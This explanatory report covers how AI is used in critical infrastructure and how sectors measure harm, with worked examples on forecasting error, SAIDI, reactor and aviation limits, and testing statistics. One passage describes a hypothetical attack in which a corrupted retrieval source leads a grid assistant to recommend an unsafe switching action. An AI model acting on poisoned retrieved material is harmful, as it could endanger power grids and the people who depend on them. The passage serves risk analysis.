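# Measuring the risk of AI in critical infrastructure, and why sectors lack a common vocabulary for it

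## How AI is used in critical infrastructure and what a risk metric must capture

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy divides them into 16 sectors, including energy, water, transport, health care, financial services and communications. Each sector has at least one lead agency, known as its sector risk management agency. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, describes this arrangement.

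The official US definition of artificial intelligence (AI) covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of objectives set by people. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, most of them outside the US, even counts ladder logic, the simple rule-based programming that has long run industrial equipment. Under such a broad definition, an engineer can learn almost nothing about a water company's risk from the fact that it "uses AI". To judge the risk, the engineer has to know what the system connects to, what kind of model it contains and what happens when it makes an error.

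### Where AI sits in a plant

Information technology (IT) stores and moves information, such as email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. A billing error can be corrected the next month, but a fault in OT can overfill a tank or open a circuit breaker, and the damage may be done before anyone notices. Engineers often picture IT and OT as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, control-room systems for a single process at level 2, site-wide systems at level 3, and the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5.

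Some AI in this stack advises a person. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research from the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical case in which a transmission grid operator buys an AI assistant to help staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and make operating decisions. The assistant retrieves material from engineering manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A staff member short of time and information accepts it. Because a person decides whether to act on the assistant's recommendations, the risk depends on both how often it makes bad ones and how likely the person is to catch them.

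Other systems are used for monitoring. At level 2, according to CISA, a model may read data from the control system and alert staff to early signs of trouble in a pump or turbine. On the IT side, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that scanning security logs for anomalies goes back to the 1990s. A monitoring system can miss a real fault, which is a false-safe error (treating a dangerous condition as safe), or it can raise too many false alarms, which distract operators, can cause needless shutdowns and may lead to further human error.

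A few AI systems control equipment directly. Some modern programmable logic controllers, the rugged computers at level 1 that open valves and start motors, run small pre-trained models that balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state without a person reviewing each output. CISA cautions that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

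Operators can give the same model different roles. CISA mentions that vendors now sell equipment with built-in models that predict how a grid's frequency will change. A utility could show such a prediction on a screen, use it to trigger an alarm, or let it disconnect load automatically. The risk would differ across these three uses even though the model's error rate would be the same.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

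A predictive model turns data into a number or a category, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or "bearing likely to fail". A language model takes a prompt in ordinary language and generates a response. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps with software tools instead of returning a single answer. Many agents are built on a language model.

Predictive models are the easiest to measure, because an engineer can compare the forecast with what later happened. A language model's answer to "why did this transformer trip?" may be partly right, or right but dangerously incomplete, so someone must decide what counts as an error before anyone can count errors. An agent's error may lie in the sequence of its actions, because each step can look reasonable while the steps together leave a plant in a bad state.

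CISA's guidance places predictive models mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mainly on the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. Its table of applications mixes established uses with potential ones, so it is a better guide to where AI could be used than to how widely it is used. A year earlier, in a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Crichton and colleagues reviewed published accounts of AI in finance, water and energy and found no explicit example of generative AI (models that produce text or other content) in OT.

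Some electric utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but uneven or unauditable outputs hinder wider use (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Utilities in New York use it for purposes including inspecting facilities, modelling outages and serving customers (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*).

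The evidence on agents is weaker. Thapa and colleagues state that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than the practices for assuring its safety are maturing. They also warn of "shadow AI", tools that staff use for troubleshooting or writing code without approval or records. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which opened work on infrastructure guidance at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in April 2026, lists agents that respond to cyberattacks autonomously among the systems that "may be used". Neither that note nor CISA's guidance names a plant where an agent operates physical equipment. On this evidence, agents in OT are mostly still planned, although predictive models are already established there. GAO's audit is consistent with this as of early 2024, when the sector agencies reported more than 150 beneficial uses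 of AI but said that their sectors had adopted it primarily for functions that were already partly automated.

Outsiders have had trouble telling the types apart. Crichton and colleagues noted that an Energy Department report discussed AI that helps control energy infrastructure without specifying whether it meant generative or traditional models. Since September 2026, New York's utility regulator has required utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). These reports still leave out how often each system acts and how often it is wrong. One expert told Wilden's publication, Utility Dive, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. Such a utility cannot calculate a failure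 rate, because it doesn't know how many times the system failed or how many times it could have failed.

### From model error to risk

A hazard is a condition that could cause harm, such as a dosing pump that can put too much chlorine into drinking water. Likelihood is the chance that a harmful event occurs, per year or per occasion. Consequence is the harm the event causes, in units such as injuries, hours without power or dollars. Risk here means the likelihood of a harmful event together with its consequence. NIST's definition, which CISA adopts, is close to this one, but other official definitions differ.

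"Together with" is deliberately looser than "multiplied by", because multiplying gives an average that hides the size of each event. An event that strikes 1,000 people once in ten years and one that strikes 100,000 people once in a thousand years both average 100 people a year, but a hospital system could absorb the smaller event and might collapse under the larger.

A risk metric is a defined quantity, with a unit and a way of measuring it, that informs an estimate of risk. Model accuracy has a unit and a way of measuring it, and people often offer it as evidence of safety, but it is not enough. In a hypothetical example, a grid operator schedules power stations to meet the forecast demand for each hour of the next day, plus a reserve of 800 megawatts (MW). Model A forecasts 100 MW too little in every hour. Model B is exactly right for 22 hours and forecasts 1,200 MW too little in each of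 the two hours of the evening peak. Both models have an average error of 100 MW over the day, but only Model B's errors exceed the reserve.

With Model A, the reserve covers the gap and nobody notices. With Model B, the reserve runs out and 400 MW of demand goes unmet for two hours, which comes to 800 megawatt-hours. The operator has to cut customers off.

Unlike the average error, root-mean-square error distinguishes Model B from Model A, but it does not reflect whether spare capacity can cover the errors. It squares each error before averaging, which gives large errors more weight, and comes to 100 MW for Model A and about 346 MW for Model B. Suppose a Model C makes the same two errors of 1,200 MW in the small hours, when several thousand megawatts of idle plant are ready to start. Its root-mean-square error is also about 346 MW, but no customers lose power.

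| Model | When it errs | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Demand unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every hour, by 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | None |
| B | Two peak hours, by 1,200 MW | 100 MW | 346 MW | 800 MWh |
| C | Two night hours, by 1,200 MW | 100 MW | 346 MW | None |

To distinguish B from C, an analyst needs to know when the errors occur and how much spare capacity the operator has at those times. Spare capacity is a property of the grid. A usable risk metric for the forecaster would be the amount of demand its errors leave unmet each year.

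### Accident and attack

In December 2023 CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), gave the sector agencies three categories of AI risk, which GAO's audit reproduces. The first is attacks using AI, in which people use AI to plan, automate or enlarge a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure, for example by tricking staff into revealing sensitive information. The second is attacks targeting AI systems, in which someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure so that it acts harmfully. The third is failures in AI design and implementation, which are malfunctions and unintended behaviour caused by poor planning, construction or operation, with no attacker involved.

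The measurements in the following sections cover attacks on AI systems and failures in their design and implementation. Operators can test the AI systems they have installed for vulnerability to both. Attackers who use AI also endanger a waterworks that has no AI, and that danger depends on the tools that criminals and foreign states have.

The two remaining categories, attacks and accidental failures, can look identical to control room operators. A grid assistant may recommend the wrong switching action because an attacker altered a manual or because the manual was ten years out of date. But the two risks must be estimated differently. An engineer can try to estimate the frequency of accidental failures from past operation. Past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks, because an attacker chooses when to act, preferring the evening peak to a quiet night, and tries again with a better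 method after a failure.

### Three tests of a metric

Three questions apply to any proposed measure of AI risk, and the first is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Average forecast error fails this test if someone presents it as a measure of blackout risk. CISA's guidance contains a subtler case, a fictional assessment of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The success metrics are a 25 per cent cut in downtime, a 15 per cent cut in maintenance costs and a 10 per cent gain in equipment effectiveness. The only entry under "Risk" is that a faulty prediction could lead to premature replacement of equipment. A generator failing without warning is surely worse. The assessment requires "reliable" failure detection but attaches no number to it, so a system could meet all three targets and still miss a failure that blacks out a hospital.

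Repeated measurements of an AI system's risk may not agree. Engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose an assistant has a 1 in 50 chance of giving an unsafe answer to a certain question. A tester who asks ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no unsafe answers, and may record a perfect score that the next tester cannot reproduce. Results can also differ because testers count failures differently, for example if one laboratory treats an incomplete warning as a failure and another does not.

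A risk metric must capture whether a test result holds in operation. Consider a fault detector that catches 95 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of healthy readings. In a laboratory test where half the readings come from faulty machines, 95 per cent of alarms are real. In a plant where one reading in 1,000 comes from a faulty machine, the same detector produces about 53 false alarms for each real one. CISA therefore tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. It also warns of model drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when a plant's data no longer resemble the training data.

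This last test is the hardest to pass, because the research behind many AI systems takes place in easier conditions than those in a plant. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI-security research relies on offline evaluations, transparent models and controlled settings, while operators have equipment they cannot stop for a test, vendor models they cannot inspect and old machinery that produces data in mixed formats. Many of the uses that Crichton and colleagues found in the literature had been tested only in laboratories or other limited trials. One, a farm irrigation system, used data from real sites, but its developers had not tried it in the field.

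### What goes into a risk figure

A risk figure must include a measure of harm, in whatever unit the sector recognises, and the rate of accidental failure. That rate is the number of demands (occasions on which the system has to act or judge correctly) in a given period, multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. A system that faces 10,000 demands a year and fails on one in 100,000 will fail about once in ten years. For attacks, the corresponding quantities are the number of attempts and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. The test doesn't measure how many attempts to expect in practice.

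Spread determines how far the harm reaches beyond the first failure. It includes common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent components fail for the same reason, for example when two utilities rely on the same vendor's faulty model. Recovery determines how long the harm lasts, and it has two parts. The first is detection-to-containment latency, the time from the onset of unsafe behaviour until operators confirm that they have contained its effects. The second is the time they then need to restore the service.

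## How each sector measures harm

Most infrastructure sectors chose their units of harm long before anyone proposed using language models in control rooms. Electricity and water companies mostly add up the service their customers lose. Nuclear and aviation engineers calculate how often a serious event may happen.

### Electricity

Utilities track outages with the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI), the time an average customer spends without power in a given period, usually a year. Hawaiian Electric's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)* gives the calculation:

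SAIDI = sum of (outage duration × customers affected) ÷ customers served

If 50,000 of a utility's 500,000 customers lose power for three hours, the outage totals 150,000 customer-hours. Dividing that by all 500,000 customers gives 0.3 hours, so the outage adds 18 minutes to the year's SAIDI.

One of those customers may be a hospital. A hospital with a single account contributes 3 of the 150,000 customer-hours, the same as an empty holiday cottage. The outage adds 18 minutes even if the hospital's backup generator fails and a patient on a ventilator dies. An outage that cut power to 5,000 customers for 30 hours would also add 18 minutes, though it would last long enough to spoil food and drain the batteries of home medical equipment.

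Utilities also exclude short outages, but the cut-off varies by country. US utilities conventionally ignore outages of five minutes or less. The Canadian Electricity Association's *System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI)* puts the cut-off at one minute in Canada and at one or three minutes in several European jurisdictions. A four-minute blackout therefore counts toward SAIDI in Toronto but not in Chicago.

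Storms are a larger exclusion. The US Energy Information Administration's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) reports that the average US customer lost 11 hours of power in 2024, nearly nine of them to major events such as hurricanes. Ordinary outages total about two hours a year. To keep storms from hiding the trend, utilities also calculate SAIDI without "major event days", when the daily figure exceeds a threshold set under an engineering standard, IEEE 1366. The agency's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) reports that outage time excluding major events rose 19 per cent there in 2025, an increase that a bad hurricane season could have masked.

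The exclusion can hide harm from AI, though. A utility with two hours of ordinary outages a year averages about 20 seconds a day. A day that adds 18 minutes is about 55 times worse and would almost certainly count as a major event. The adjusted figure would then exclude the outage in the example, even if faulty software had caused it in fine weather.

Putting the major events back in creates a different problem. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI*, studied outage records from five US utilities and found that large events vary in size by orders of magnitude. At one utility in the Northeast, events at least ten times larger were only about seven times rarer. With a pattern like that, the biggest events dominate the total, and the average never settles down however many years of data the utility collects. Ahmad and Dobson's alternative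 takes the logarithm of each large event before adding:

SALEDI = (1 ÷ years of data) × sum of ln(M ÷ M<sub>large</sub>)

Here M is the minutes lost per customer served in one event, and M<sub>large</sub> is the threshold at which an event counts as large. The result is stable enough to calculate from two to five years of records, but it is not very sensitive to catastrophes. With the threshold Ahmad and Dobson chose for western Massachusetts, about 15 seconds per customer, an 18-minute event adds 4.3 to the sum and a 180-minute event adds only 6.6.

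To decide how many power stations a region needs, planners simulate many possible years. Expected unserved energy is the electricity that customers would want and the grid could not supply, averaged over those simulations. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the continent's grid reliability regulator, classes a region as high risk if its expected unserved energy exceeds 0.002 per cent of annual demand, or 20 parts per million. A region is also high risk if it expects more than 2.4 hours of shortfall a year or misses the target its own regulator has set.

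Most of those regional targets follow an older rule, that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years (0.1 days a year). The rule doesn't account for the depth or length of a shortage, so a brief shortage of 50 megawatts counts the same as a ten-hour shortage of 5,000. The newer measures can also give conflicting results. In the Basin area of the western US grid, NERC projects three hours of shortfall in 2027, which is above the high-risk limit. But it projects unserved energy of just 0.04 parts per million, far below even the limit for elevated risk, evidently because the expected shortages are very shallow.

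Unserved energy is the easiest of these measures to connect to a forecasting model. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, is expected to have 797 megawatt-hours (MWh) of unserved energy in all of 2027. Forecast errors by the hypothetical Model B in two hours at the evening peak left 800 MWh unserved in one day. But the assessment behind the MISO figure covers only the high-voltage system, and 80 per cent of supply interruptions start in the local distribution networks below it. The assessment also does not specifically address cyberattacks.

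### Nuclear power and aviation

Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year in which the fuel overheats badly enough to suffer serious damage. Engineers calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks accidents into sequences of events and assigns each a probability. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses it to judge proposed changes to a plant:

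- It will consider a change that adds less than one in a million per reactor-year, usually without asking for the plant's total.
- It will consider an increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the plant's total is below one in 10,000.
- It would not normally consider a larger increase.

If each of 100 reactors had a one-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, the fleet would have one core-damage accident a century on average. Such an accident might harm nobody outside the plant, so the NRC applies a second set of limits, ten times stricter, to large early releases of radioactive material. It describes all these limits as indicative because the results depend on the model's assumptions.

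Aviation's best-known figure is one in a billion, which is about the highest average probability per flight hour that any single catastrophic failure condition should have. The figure appears in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aircraft, which defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

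The number dates from the 1960s, when British officials certifying Concorde put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave one per 10 million hours. Checking that all possible faults together stayed under this limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.

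The FAA still uses the resulting number because aircraft built under it have proved acceptably safe, but it does not treat the number as a target for accident rates or accept it alone as proof of safety. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. If the failure of an AI component alone would bring down an aircraft, the manufacturer therefore could not justify the component just by calculating a tiny failure rate for it. The FAA also considers it infeasible for now to quantify crew errors, which would matter for any AI system that advises a pilot.

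### Water, health care and finance

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, measures supply interruptions in minutes lost per customer, much like SAIDI, but counts only interruptions of three hours or more. If the 50,000 customers in the electricity example had lost water for three hours instead, the interruption would again add 18 minutes. If engineers had restored supply ten minutes sooner, the interruption would still have added 17 minutes to the electricity figure but nothing to the water figure. Southern Water's *Reporting Criteria* counts household and non-household properties alike, so a hospital again counts as one customer.

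Ofwat's target for water supply interruptions is five minutes a year. Only four of 17 companies met the slightly looser target for 2023/24, and several companies appealed against the new one to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA's *Final decision volume 3* gives those companies a target that falls gradually to five minutes by 2029/30. Southern Water had complained that the target didn't account for severe weather. Ofwat opposed any exclusion, arguing that companies can prepare for storms and respond to them well or badly. Unlike electric utilities, which can leave hurricanes out of their adjusted figures, water companies have to count interruptions caused by storms.

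Health researchers measure the harm from unsafe drinking water, which minutes without water don't capture, in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost. Researchers add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with an illness, weighted by its severity. Dying ten years early counts as ten DALYs, as does living for 20 years with a condition weighted at 0.5. *Human health impact of chemical contaminants in drinking water* (2011), from the Dutch water research institute KWR, puts the total burden of disease in the Netherlands at 273,000 DALYs per million people a year. A common target for a contaminant in drinking water is one-millionth of a DALY per person per year, or about 32 seconds of healthy life.

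Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) can also express harm in health care. If an outage kills a hospital patient on a ventilator who would otherwise have lived for 30 years in good health, the harm is 30 DALYs. A DALY figure would not include the disruption from a cancelled clinic if nobody became sicker as a result.

Financial firms measure potential losses in money. One measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst 2.5 per cent of 1,000 trading days, a bank averages its losses on the 25 worst days. The measure focuses on rare disasters, and power engineers have borrowed it under the name conditional value at risk. Ahmad and Dobson warn that outages vary so much that a reliable estimate from utility records can require an impractical amount of data. In finance, the measure covers only the bank's own losses, so a failure that leaves a million people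 unable to pay for food could barely change the result if the bank lost little money.

| Measure | Unit and exposure base | Threshold | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIDI (US) | Minutes per customer per year | Varies by utility | Outages of five minutes or less; major event days in the adjusted version |
| Expected unserved energy | Share of annual demand | 0.002% (high risk) | Faults in local networks |
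| One day in ten years | Days of shortfall per year | 0.1 | Depth and length of the shortfall |
| Core damage frequency | Accidents per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 | Harm outside the plant |
| Catastrophic failure condition | Probability per flight hour, for each condition | About 1 in a billion | Sabotage |
| Water supply interruptions (England and Wales) | Minutes per property per year | 5 by 2029/30 | Interruptions under three hours |
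| DALY | Years of healthy life lost | One-millionth per person per year (drinking water) | Lost service that makes nobody ill |
| Expected shortfall | Money lost over a set period | Set by the firm or its regulator | Losses to anyone else |

### Why nobody can simply add or rank these figures

Minutes, deaths and damaged reactor cores are different things, so adding them together would be meaningless. The figures also differ in exposure base, the quantity of activity over which an analyst counts events. Whether the reactor guideline or the aviation limit is stricter depends on whether the comparison uses a single aircraft failure condition or the whole aircraft. The reactor guideline of one in 10,000 per year is about 11 in a billion per hour. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is about 11 times stricter, but it applies to one failure condition out of an assumed 100. An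 aircraft with all 100 at the limit would have a total of 100 in a billion per flight hour, about nine times the reactor figure. Neither comparison accounts for how many people each accident would harm. Engineers often use another base for emergency shutdown equipment, specifying it by failures per demand, in bands called safety integrity levels.

The choice of base can be disputed within a single sector. English water companies report pollution incidents per 10,000 kilometres of sewer. Anglian Water argued to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that this made its record look worse than it was, because pumping stations and treatment works also cause pollution and it has more of them per kilometre of sewer than other companies. It asked for a target 24 per cent higher. The CMA kept sewer length as the base, so comparisons between companies still depend partly on which assets they own.

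Adding figures can also mislead when they share a unit. A city's electricity and water companies both report minutes lost, but the electricity total may leave out hurricanes, and the water total leaves out interruptions shorter than three hours. The NRC urges care even in combining the risks from fire, flood and earthquake at a single nuclear plant. Those risks can validly be added, but analysts often use more pessimistic assumptions for the smaller ones to save effort, which can distort both the total and each hazard's apparent share of it.

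### Converting harm to money

Economists compare harms measured in different units by converting them to money. The value of lost load is what customers would pay to avoid losing a unit of electricity. The value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

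If each customer uses one kilowatt, the three-hour outage cuts off 150 MWh. At an invented but plausible value of lost load of $10,000 per MWh, that costs $1.5 million. One death in the hospital adds $10 million. Pricing therefore makes the hospital the largest part of the total, which SAIDI can't do, but only if somebody has counted the death.

In practice, the prices can be arbitrary. English and Welsh water companies used to survey their own customers to value service failures, and the values varied between companies with "no credible underlying drivers", according to Ofwat's *Using collaborative customer research to set outcome delivery incentive rates* (2023). Ofwat responded by leading one study for all companies. Researchers showed people pairs of failures, such as a six-hour loss of water and a serious pollution incident, and asked which would affect their household more. A common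 study removes unexplained differences between companies, but it is less useful for valuing a rare regional disaster or a failure that affects a hospital, because respondents were judging the effect on their own homes.

The moral objection is that rich people can pay more to avoid harm, so prices based on willingness to pay favour protecting them. Governments can answer much of this objection by using one value for every life. Defenders of pricing add that operators price lives even when they refuse to name a price, since one that rejects a $20 million safeguard expected to save one life has implicitly valued that life at less than $20 million. This seems right, and it supports pricing as a way to choose between safeguards, but a regulator would still want the deaths and lost hours published alongside the total so that others can apply different prices.

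### Severity scales

Engineers who distrust putting a price on harm often sort it into ranked classes. People can usually agree that one class is worse than another even when they can't agree on a price. The FAA uses five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". England's Environment Agency uses four categories of pollution incident, from major (category 1) to no impact (category 4).

Ranks order harms by severity but don't measure how much worse one is than another. The pollution scale doesn't indicate whether ten minor incidents are worse than one major one, and a crash that kills two people falls in the same FAA class as one that kills 200. Averaging the category numbers, or multiplying them by a likelihood score as some risk matrices do, treats ranks as if they were measured amounts.

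The FAA's scale gives each severity class a written description and its own permitted frequency, so an engineer can check one failure condition at a time without adding classes together. This works well for certifying a design, but it doesn't help someone total the harm from a year of assorted incidents.

The boundaries between harm categories can also change. For 2026 to 2030, the Environment Agency stopped letting water companies ask it to downgrade sewage discharges from category 3 to category 4 on the grounds that they had no impact. The target for pollution incidents covers categories 1 to 3, so recorded incidents will rise even if pollution does not. According to the CMA, Ofwat could not estimate the effect from past data and proposed resetting the English target each year to the median of what companies report. People could easily blame a sewer-monitoring AI installed in 2026 for the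 increase in recorded incidents.

### Attributing harm to an AI component

Suppose a storm caused the three-hour outage, and an AI scheduling tool then sent the repair crew to the wrong substation. The crew would have restored power in two hours with the right instructions, so the tool's error added the third hour, which accounts for 50,000 customer-hours, or 6 of the 18 minutes.

To get that number, an investigator needs a record of what the tool recommended, evidence that the dispatcher acted on it, and an estimate of how long the repair would have taken without the tool. The estimate is harder to get because a dispatcher working alone might have picked the same wrong substation. If the expert quoted in Utility Dive is right about utilities' records, most utilities would struggle to produce the record of what the tool recommended.

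Harm is harder to add up when an outage has more than one cause. Suppose an AI monitor missed an overheating transformer, and a technician skipped the inspection that would also have caught it. Either one could have prevented the outage, so a test of "what would have happened otherwise" assigns all 150,000 customer-hours to each of them, for a total of twice the harm that occurred. Investigators can split the hours by an agreed rule, but the shares would then be set by convention rather than measured.

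The NRC asks how much a change to a nuclear plant would add to core damage frequency, so engineers calculate the risk with and without the change. They could assess an AI component the same way if they had a credible failure rate for it.

Public health researchers face a similar problem with stomach illness, which people can catch from food, water or one another. *Evolution of regulatory targets* (Sinclair, 2015) explains that investigators usually cannot trace a single case to its source unless it belongs to an outbreak they are studying. If a utility similarly cannot trace a single outage to an AI tool, it might compare outages across similar districts with and without the tool. It would need many districts, and it would have to be sure that it hadn't installed the tool first in the districts that were already most reliable.

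Existing statistics are little help in measuring the harm AI has caused. According to the EIA, US utilities sort interruptions by whether they stem from major events, vegetation near power lines or atypical utility operations. None of these categories is specific to AI. An outage that began with a bad AI recommendation might be counted under atypical operations, or under major events if it was large enough. SAIDI and the English water measure are totals of lost minutes with no breakdown by cause, and the nuclear and aviation figures are calculations about future accidents, not records of past ones. New York's new reports on utilities' use of AI could at best show that a model was in use during an outage. For now, an analyst has to estimate harm from how often the AI component fails and what each failure would do.

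## How often an AI system fails without an attacker

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails any one time it is needed. For a switch that stops a pump before a fuel tank overflows, a demand occurs each time the tank gets too full. If that happens once every two years and the switch fails one time in 200, the tank will overflow about once in 400 years.

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety equipment with electrical or programmable parts, sorts functions like this one into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Each level after that is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The tank switch, at 1 in 200, would be at level 2. These bands apply to functions needed at most once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard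 limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

Engineers can often calculate the figure for hardware from how quickly its parts wear out. Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians test it once a year. A fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the valve is unable to work for about half a year in every 100 years and will fail on roughly one demand in 200.

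That calculation doesn't work for a trained model, because models don't wear out. A model that misreads a certain pattern of sensor readings will misread it every time, from the first day. IEC 61508 calls such faults systematic. Ordinary software has them too, and the standard deals with them mostly through rules on how engineers specify, review and test code. But nobody can check each of the millions of numbers in a neural network against a requirement. To measure a model's failure rate, engineers have to test it on many demands and count the failures.

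### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a model fails each demand with the same probability p, and its result on one demand has no bearing on its result on the next. The chance that it gets through n demands without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An engineer who has seen n demands and no failures can work out how large p could be before such a clean run would be surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5 per cent:

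(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system handles n demands without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure probability is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An engineer needs about 3,000 demands without a failure to support a claim of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed to support the weakest value in the band |
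|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 29,956 |

A system worse than the limit would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The chance that a passing system meets the limit also depends on how good the engineer had reason to think it was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

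A system that meets the limit can still fail this test. A model that fails once in 2,000 demands, half the rate that a 1-in-1,000 limit allows, has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 demands without a failure. If it fails once, the engineer needs about 4,700 demands in total, with no second failure, to support the same limit. Fixing the fault and repeating the same cases doesn't help, because the developers have adjusted the model to those cases.

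*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes that the true failure probability is about half the permitted one. It then uses a power analysis, which controls both the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of accepting a bad one. If an engineer sets those chances at the common values of 20 and 5 per cent respectively, such an analysis gives roughly 20,000 test demands for a permitted failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The system may fail a few of them and still pass.

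Real demands arrive too slowly to provide enough tests. A function that faces one demand a year would take 3,000 years to reach 3,000 demands at one plant, or ten years at 300 identical plants. Engineers therefore use simulated or recorded demands, and the limit they calculate on the failure rate holds only if those demands are similar to real ones.

### What counts as a demand and as a failure

The same system can have very different failure rates depending on the unit the tester picks. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that has to detect a certain sign while an aircraft taxis. The safety analysis allows it to miss the sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera takes several images of each sign, and the system confirms a detection after it has recognised the sign in enough of them. The developers therefore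 need to convert the limit per operation into a miss rate per image.

Suppose the camera takes five images and the system needs to recognise the sign in two, so it fails if it misses the sign in four or five. If misses are independent, the model can miss the sign in 8 per cent of images and still fail in fewer than 2 operations in 10,000. Testing then appears to need little data. A tester needs only 36 images without a miss to support a miss rate of 8 per cent per image, compared with about 15,000 taxi operations to support the limit directly.

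The lower failure rate depends entirely on the model's errors being independent from one photograph to the next. Five photographs taken within a few seconds show the same sign in the same light, and if mud covers part of the sign, the model may miss it in all five. If the model always missed the sign in either all five photographs or none, the failure rate per operation would be 8 per cent, 400 times the limit.

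Testers also have to decide how much of an answer must be right for it to count as correct. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 300 questions about synthetic records from 761 pieces of electrical equipment. On questions that required comparing several devices, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 74.0 per cent of the parts of its answers right but only 48.7 per cent of the complete answers. Its failure rate was therefore 26 or 51 per cent, depending on the counting rule. The higher figure is the relevant one for a maintenance planner who acts on the whole answer.

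### Test cases that resemble one another

*AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) reports no failures in 120 test sessions of an agent that sets up grid simulations from written instructions. The researchers, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, used a synthetic grid with 10,000 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect). They asked the agent to simulate a short circuit at one bus, simulate short circuits at four buses in parallel, and add a large load before simulating a short circuit at the same bus. They ran each of these three tasks ten times with each of four language models. In every session, the agent issued the right commands and its results matched those of a human engineer.

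With 120 independent demands, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.5 per cent. But a utility would use one model, and each model ran only 30 sessions, which gives a limit of 9.5 per cent. The sessions also repeated just three tasks. The repeats indicate that a model's built-in randomness seldom makes it fail on those tasks, but they are little help in predicting how it will handle new requests. For that, the utility has a sample of only three, and the limit is 63 per cent.

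In two of the 30 sessions with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, the written report gave one bus the voltage of another and so understated the voltage drop from the new load by a factor of six. Tsybina and colleagues point out that an automatic check of the numbers would not catch this, because each number was correct on its own. Both sessions count as failures for an operator who reads only the report.

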